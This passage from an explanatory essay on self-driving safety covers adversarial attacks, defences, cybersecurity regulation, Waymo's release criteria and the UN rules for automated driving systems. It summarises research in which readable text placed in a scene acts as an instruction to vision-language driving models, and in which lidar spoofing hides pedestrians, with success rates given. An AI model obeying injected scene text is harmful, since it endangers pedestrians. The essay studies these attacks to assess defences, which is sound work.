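Under attack, the model that mentioned the pedestrian most often did so in 48.2% of frames but still advised accelerating in 68.4%, so it did both in at least 16.6%. Part of this overlap may come from the scoring, which searched the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and would also count a sentence saying there was no pedestrian. If the overlap is real, better recognition alone would not make such a model safe.

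In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied a different weakness by placing readable text in the scene that the model could treat as an instruction. Their highest success rates were 81.8% on a driving system that worked from images and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. Simple signs sometimes failed, and in two examples the driving system ignored the text and correctly decided to stop for pedestrians.

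A car has to obey signs such as "road closed", so developers can't solve this by making it ignore all text. It needs a way to judge which words to obey. An ordinary sign detector doesn't need this because it only recognizes a fixed list of signs.

The sign study is a reason for caution about the simulated results. Attacks that worked about half the time on research networks succeeded in only 6.67% of attempts on commercial cars. Fernandez and colleagues have not yet tested their attacks on a real road or test track. But their three models had no established protection that might cause a similar drop, and Burbano and colleagues' test on a real vehicle shows that at least the text attacks can work outside the simulator.

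### What the defences achieved

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them so that the sensor can recognise its own. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also hinder attackers. Sato and colleagues report that varied timing defeats the usual method of inserting false objects. In their tests on two lidars with marked pulses, the ordinary removal attack deleted at most about 20% of the points in the targeted area. A version modified to work against marked pulses deleted 96% on one lidar and 100% on the other.

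Another defence compares sensors that an attacker can't easily deceive in the same way. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) studied false lidar signals that cause a vehicle to misjudge its own position. Their defence estimates the vehicle's movement from its motion sensors, which laser light does not affect, and compares that estimate with the movement calculated from the lidar data. It detected the attacks accurately and reduced the error in position. This check can't reveal that an attack has hidden a pedestrian from the lidar, because motion sensors measure only the vehicle's own movement.

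Cameras and radar could reveal a false lidar signal. Sato and colleagues expect combining different sensors to help but consider it far from sufficient, because other researchers have found weaknesses in each type. They did not test such a combination. A car that compares its sensors also needs a rule for when they disagree. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar detects an empty road, the car can brake, but it will also brake for the camera's false alarms. Uber's braking delay in Tempe was a response to false alarms too.

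A car's software can also try to detect that someone has manipulated its input. Sato and colleagues think this should not be hard for the removal attacks, because the lidar data become conspicuously disordered. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones. The two claims are compatible, because the disorder of the whole picture can reveal the attack even though the software can't sort the false points from the real ones and recover the hidden pedestrian. The software has then detected only that the lidar is unreliable. Sato and colleagues recommend slowing down as a simple measure, but admit that the right response depends on the situation.

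*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences against manipulated images on a common set of tests, including attacks adapted to the defence. It left attacks printed on real surfaces to future work, so good results on these tests would not show that a defence works on the road.

Some systems accept an observation only if several successive frames agree. This filters out brief errors, but the failures that Fernandez and colleagues provoked lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 frames, taken half a second apart. They conclude that a rule requiring three to five frames to agree would fail. This is a reasonable inference, although they did not build and test such a filter. The sign memory in commercial cars instead keeps a single correct observation, so it can help only if the car recognises the sign correctly at least once.

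### Simpler sabotage and shared software

Anyone who wants to cause a crash can more easily remove a stop sign or throw a rock, which requires no knowledge of neural networks and endangers human drivers too. Sato and colleagues concede that their equipment is costly, but answer that a lidar attack, unlike throwing rocks, targets the technology itself, so someone might use it to damage a robotaxi service's reputation. This suggests a motive but doesn't make the attack any easier. The objection about cost is weaker for altered signs, which Wang describes as cheap to produce, but their low cost matters less if 28 out of 30 combinations have no effect.

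The opposing concern is that all the cars in a fleet run the same software, so an attack that works on one should work on the rest, much as several Waymo cars entered the same closed lanes. The sign study offers some support, since an attack that worked on one car model succeeded in all three attempts but did not affect other models. This is reassuring for a manufacturer whose customers drive many different models. A robotaxi company has less of this protection because it may run a single model and software version.

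Still, a sign or a light signal at the roadside reaches only the cars that pass it, just as a missing stop sign does, so an attacker would have to act in many places to affect a whole fleet. But an attacker who learns what works can reuse that knowledge everywhere, and once it becomes public, other people can use it too. The company has a similar advantage, because it can quickly repair or restrict a whole fleet, as Waymo did with its school bus hotfix and its freeway restrictions.

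That response depends on noticing the attack. If an attack makes a car miss a pedestrian, the log may show what looks like an ordinary recognition error, and engineers who treat it as a rare accident will give it a low priority. The availability of simpler sabotage is a good reason to expect few such attacks, but a weaker reason to leave a known weakness unrepaired, because the number of attempts could change much faster than the operational profile does.

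### UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434

Many countries have binding rules on vehicle cybersecurity. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new type of vehicle. It has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to the security company VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The United States approves vehicles under a different system and does not apply the regulation, so Waymo's American service is not bound by it.

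A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning its procedures for finding, assessing and treating risks. The procedures must cover development, production and the years vehicles remain on the road after production ends. The certificate is valid for at most three years.

For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies and test whether the protection works. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, focusing on the highest risks. Afterwards the manufacturer must keep watching for attacks, record data for analysing them, and report at least once a year on whether its protection still works. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate.

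An annex to the regulation lists threats that every assessment must consider. Most concern computers and communication, such as false positioning messages, malicious software and tampered updates. The list also includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, which is close to a lidar attack, but it doesn't mention altered road signs. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so altered signs are not automatically exempt. However, the regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and altering a sign doesn't touch any component. An authority could reasonably decide either way on whether the regulation covers altered signs.

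The regulation sets no maximum success rate for attacks, but it requires manufacturers to notify the authority of every modification that affects a vehicle's cybersecurity performance. Retraining can change which altered signs a network misreads, so under a strict reading manufacturers would have to report many routine updates of learned components.

ISO/SAE 21434 gives engineers a process for this work. They identify what they need to protect, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the possible harm and feasibility of each attack. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. The standard does not prescribe particular technologies. It appears in the regulation only in a footnote, as an example of the knowledge that assessors should have. The official interpretation document also refers to it, as a UN record on GlobalAutoRegs shows, and VicOne describes it as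 widely used to meet the regulation.

Estimates of attack risk use feasibility where ordinary risk estimates use frequency. Developers can judge feasibility from the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, access and equipment that an attack requires, without knowing how many people will try it. The rating can become outdated as soon as somebody publishes a better attack, which is one reason UNECE requires manufacturers to keep their assessments current. Laboratory success rates are also an unreliable basis for the rating. Wang and colleagues tried three attacks, and one of their two versions of the attack with the lowest published success rate (18.9%) hid the stop sign from one commercial car in all three attempts.

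## Waymo's release criteria and the UN regulation: deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable

Before a robotaxi company deploys a new software version without a human driver, someone has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Road tests, scenario coverage and simulation each leave part of that risk unmeasured, and nobody can predict how many people will try to attack the cars. In 2025, Waymo published the criteria it uses for this decision. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules that would require manufacturers to justify such decisions to an authority.

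Waymo's release criteria and the UN regulation both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A system can meet this definition and still occasionally hurt people, as long as its residual risk stays below the acceptable level. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which sets out terms for risk in automated driving, treats "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms and leaves the level to the acceptance criteria. A company's statement that its cars pose no unreasonable risk is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its criteria.

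### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, list twelve criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies these criteria before safety-relevant software updates, expansion into new areas and changes of vehicle.

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| System safety | Analyses of what could go wrong in the car and its operation, with the likelihood and worst plausible harm of each cause |
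| Cybersecurity | Known weaknesses, rated by the difficulty of an attack and the harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Test results for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts started by other road users, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions and near misses, compared with human crash rates |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
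| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of scenarios, and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause severe injuries, and performance in them |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, rated by likelihood and severity |
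| Field safety | Continuous monitoring of the fleet in service |

Several of these criteria concern the company's work rather than the car's driving. For system safety, for example, reviewers check whether engineers have completed the planned analyses and carried out the resulting safety measures.

The model driver in the collision avoidance tests is never impaired and always watches the conflict, which makes it a stricter standard than the average human. In each scenario, Waymo rates the ADS as better than, equal to or worse than the model driver, based on whether the ADS crashes and how severe the crash is. Waymo grades the scenarios in groups, and each group has its own minimum score. A release can therefore do worse than the model driver in some scenarios and still pass.

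For predicted collision risk, analysts estimate crashes per million miles at each level of severity. They use collisions and near misses from testing and past operation, and simulate how some of these events could have ended differently. They also check whether the new release is predicted to crash more often than earlier ones. Some of the data come from older software, so analysts must judge how relevant those data still are. Zhao and colleagues' method would require analysts to state the probability that the new version is no worse, whereas Favarò and colleagues mention only differing degrees of confidence.

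The high severity criterion addresses unknown hazards, which ISO 21448 calls area 3. Reviewers look at how often testers still find new situations that could cause severe injury. If testers rarely find them, few common situations of this kind probably remain undiscovered, at least in the places and conditions where testers have looked.

Favarò and colleagues left all numerical thresholds out of the paper because they think industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Where the high severity criterion calls for a minimum frequency, they print ">X%". The closest the paper comes to a public limit is the rating "very low". If an individual risk is still above that rating after engineers have tried to reduce it, Waymo tracks it as an escalated issue, which someone has to review and approve and which has a deadline for resolution. This seems to allow a release while some of these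 issues remain open.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a target after seeing a disappointing result. But outsiders cannot tell how demanding the targets are.

### The Safety Board's decision

At Waymo, each method has an owner who proposes targets and reports on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which has already approved the targets, then approves or rejects the release.

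No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues do not think anyone can currently add up such different risks in a fully quantitative way. No criterion has formal priority, and a single failing indicator seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so. The Board could therefore, in principle, approve a release that missed one of its targets.

There is a good case for this flexibility, because a formula would need weights for comparing, say, a stranded car with a cybersecurity weakness, and choosing those weights would also require judgement. But a company under commercial pressure can find reasons to accept a weak result, and without a fixed rule it is difficult to show afterwards that the Board should have refused.

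The Board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude a condition such as dense fog from the ODD, introduce the version gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where the risk is less certain. A mileage limit does not change the risk per mile, but it reduces the expected number of injuries before the next review. If an unnoticed fault injures someone once in 10 million miles, a limit of 1 million miles holds that number to 0.1.

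Waymo's paper appeared a few months before the August 2025 release that made its cars pass stopped school buses. The company has not published its review of that release, but the criteria suggest how such a regression could get through. Waymo compares a release with earlier versions on predicted collisions, and the cars passed buses without hitting anyone. The rules of the road criterion should cover stopped school buses, but only if the scenario groups include a car that has stopped and might set off too early. The criterion for impeded progress counts delays to other vehicles against a release, so a car that moves on quickly could score better on it. Reviewers would have to notice that the better score came from breaking a rule covered by another criterion.

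### Safety cases and UL 4600

The top claim of Waymo's safety case is that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and the twelve criteria form the main branches beneath it. Under each criterion are further claims about why it is reasonable and why Waymo's method can show whether a release meets it. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) divides the hazards into three categories: architectural (the vehicle, sensors and computers), behavioural (how the car drives) and in-service operational (such as remote assistance and maintenance).

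A hypothetical safety case might claim that the car stays out of closed freeway lanes. It would support this with claims that the test scenarios represent real closures, that the simulator reproduces cones as the sensors detect them, and that the car passed the tests. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail even if the evidence is accurate. For instance, if every simulated closure has evenly spaced cones, the passed tests don't support the claim about real closures. The company would then have to add tests, restrict the ODD or weaken the claim.

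People who have built a test programme are poorly placed to find its defeaters. At Waymo, safety specialists who did not develop the methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This should help, but all the reviewers Favarò and colleagues describe work inside the company.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American standards organisation UL, is built around the safety case. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University originated the standard, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. It lists subjects that the safety case must address, which helps reviewers find omissions, but it sets no maximum crash rate. A company that follows it still has to choose an acceptable level of risk and defend that choice.

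### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for ADS (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that UN Regulation No. 185 will be binding in places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and that members will recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, and has legal force only where a country writes it into its own law.

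Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected it to take effect after about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted under the treaty and enter into force at the end of January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027. According to the procedure in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the global technical regulation needed only the forum's vote to be established. Each country now has to decide what to do with it.

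The rules have four main parts:

- **Safety management audit.** The manufacturer needs procedures for managing safety from development until the vehicles go out of use, and auditors check them.
- **Safety case.** The manufacturer submits its argument and evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Tests.** The evidence must come from simulation, closed tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible. Under the draft that Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes, authorities can demand demonstrations or additional tests.
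- **Monitoring in service.** Vehicles must record safety data. Manufacturers report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety figures every year.

Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD among the events to report. Illegally passing a school bus without a collision does not clearly fit any of these categories, although their list may be incomplete.

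The framework also assumes that a car's software does not keep learning on the road in ways that change how it drives. If so, the version on the road stays the same as the one the authority assessed until the next update. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities oversee a company's procedures for developing AI instead of approving every updated model again, according to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. That would save a lot of work, but the school bus regression shows that a single update can greatly affect safety.

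The rules require an ADS to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft contained general requirements, such as that the ADS's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley found no numerical performance limits in it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text for the official guidance, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a careful driver. They could compare the ADS with a model driver or assess its behaviour directly, and the guidance would not favour either approach.

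An authority applying these rules would have to make much the same judgement as Waymo's Safety Board, but it would not profit from the release. How well this works will depend on details that are still undecided. A British paper from September 2026, also in GlobalAutoRegs' index, points out that some requirements have no corresponding provision for assessing them. Japan has asked for a discussion of end-to-end systems because investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident inside a single large network. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, regards the rules as a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

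In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and there is no federal safety standard specifically for ADS yet. NHTSA deals with defects afterwards, through investigations and recalls. It is also updating its voluntary guidance for ADS and is accepting public comments until July 2027.

### Three standards applied to one fleet

"Better than the average human driver" is the easiest standard to express as a number. Koopman (2023) cites 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2019. The rate for careful and competent drivers is presumably lower, but it can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The absence of unreasonable risk is the most flexible standard, since it can include limits on average risk, limits on risk in particular situations, or requirements for the quality of the company's work.

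Suppose a fleet drives 10 billion miles. At the 2019 rate, average human drivers would have been involved in 110 deaths over that distance. The other figures below are invented and do not include random variation.

| Deaths in 10 billion miles | Average human drivers | Careful and competent drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road workers in closed lanes | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 105 | 50 | 30 |
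| Total | 110 | 52 | 50 |

The fleet passes the average-driver standard, with 55% fewer deaths. It fails the careful-driver standard in closed lanes, where it kills ten times as many road workers as careful drivers would. An assessor who compared only total deaths would pass the fleet under this standard too, because its total of 50 is slightly lower than the careful drivers' 52. The proposed UN guidance would leave the manufacturer to choose and explain a method of comparison, so the authority would have to notice what a comparison of totals left out.

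Whether the fleet's risk is unreasonable depends on the criteria. The fleet fails if the criteria limit the risk to any one group. It could also fail under "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle Koopman lists that requires a company to reduce each known risk unless the cost is extreme. If the company could keep its cars away from most closures at little cost, leaving the danger in place would be hard to justify, regardless of the fleet's total risk.

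*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found a related gap in two older rules, UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The review found it unclear how manufacturers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics, the example given in the EU regulation.

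The problem might go unnoticed in a crash record for years, because there would be too few deaths for anyone to recognise a pattern. Over 271 million miles, the distance in Waymo's record, the invented fleet would be involved in an average of 1.4 deaths, about 0.5 of them in closed lanes.

### Koopman's criticism and the cost of delay

The invented fleet saves 75 people outside the closed lanes, but 15 more road workers die than with average human drivers. Koopman and University of Miami law professor Widen call this risk transfer in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They argue that a fleet must meet several conditions at the same time. It should be safer than human drivers in comparable conditions, without shifting risk onto vulnerable people or driving negligently. It should also conform to industry standards, meet regulators' requirements for risk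 in specific situations, and address ethical and equity concerns.

Koopman (2024) cites San Francisco's Tenderloin, an economically distressed district, as a real example of risk transfer. The city's fire department recorded 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in the Tenderloin, and two serious crashes involving the operator Cruise happened at the district's edge. The figures raise a reasonable concern but do not prove that robotaxis endanger the district disproportionately, because robotaxis may drive there often and the fire department may receive more calls there than elsewhere. To find out, researchers would need the fleet's mileage and the number of emergency calls in each district. Waymo's criteria include a separate assessment of pedestrians and cyclists, but none of the twelve covers how risk is divided between neighbourhoods.

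Koopman's point about negligence concerns single acts. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus has broken the law, even after 30 years without a crash. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* counts such passes as safety incidents even if nobody is hurt, along with blocking fire trucks and driving against traffic. AutoVision News reports that Koopman has proposed that lawmakers give a "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human one. The computer would have this duty whenever it was steering. If it asked the human to take over, or the human ignored warnings to pay attention, the duty would pass to the human only after ten seconds. If such a rule had applied to test cars in 2018, the duty in Tempe would probably have remained with Uber's software, because it sounded its warning only 0.2 seconds before impact.

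Waymo's researchers accept part of this criticism. Favarò and colleagues cite Koopman and Widen's paper when they call the choice between average results and behaviour in single events a false one, and Waymo's criteria cover both. But Waymo keeps its targets secret, so nobody outside the company can check how much bad behaviour in single events it tolerates when the average is good.

The main reply to Koopman is that delay also leads to deaths. If the hypothetical fleet would drive its 10 billion miles in one year, postponing its launch by a year to solve the closed-lane problem would result in 110 deaths instead of 50. The delay would save 15 road workers, but 75 more other people would die. Anyone who defends the delay has to explain why preventing those 15 deaths matters more than preventing the 75.

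The argument is strong if the fleet's death rate is known, but before a release that rate is only a prediction. Even Waymo's long record does not yet give a statistically firm result for deaths alone. The benefit of an early launch is therefore uncertain, and a weakness in the shared software can affect every car at once.

Koopman adds a practical objection in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*. He thinks that news about individual failures affects public trust more than averages do, so careless behaviour could itself delay the technology. He does not measure this effect, but regulators have also given individual failures more weight than averages. California barred Waymo from its freeways because its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes, despite the company's low rate of injury crashes on city streets.

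A company can also launch with restrictions. If the invented fleet avoided closed lanes and human drivers made the affected trips, the expected number of deaths would be 5 among road workers and 30 among everyone else. That total of 35 compares with 50 for an unrestricted launch and 110 for a year's delay. Waymo's Safety Board can impose this kind of restriction when it approves a release, but only if someone has already discovered that closed lanes are a problem.
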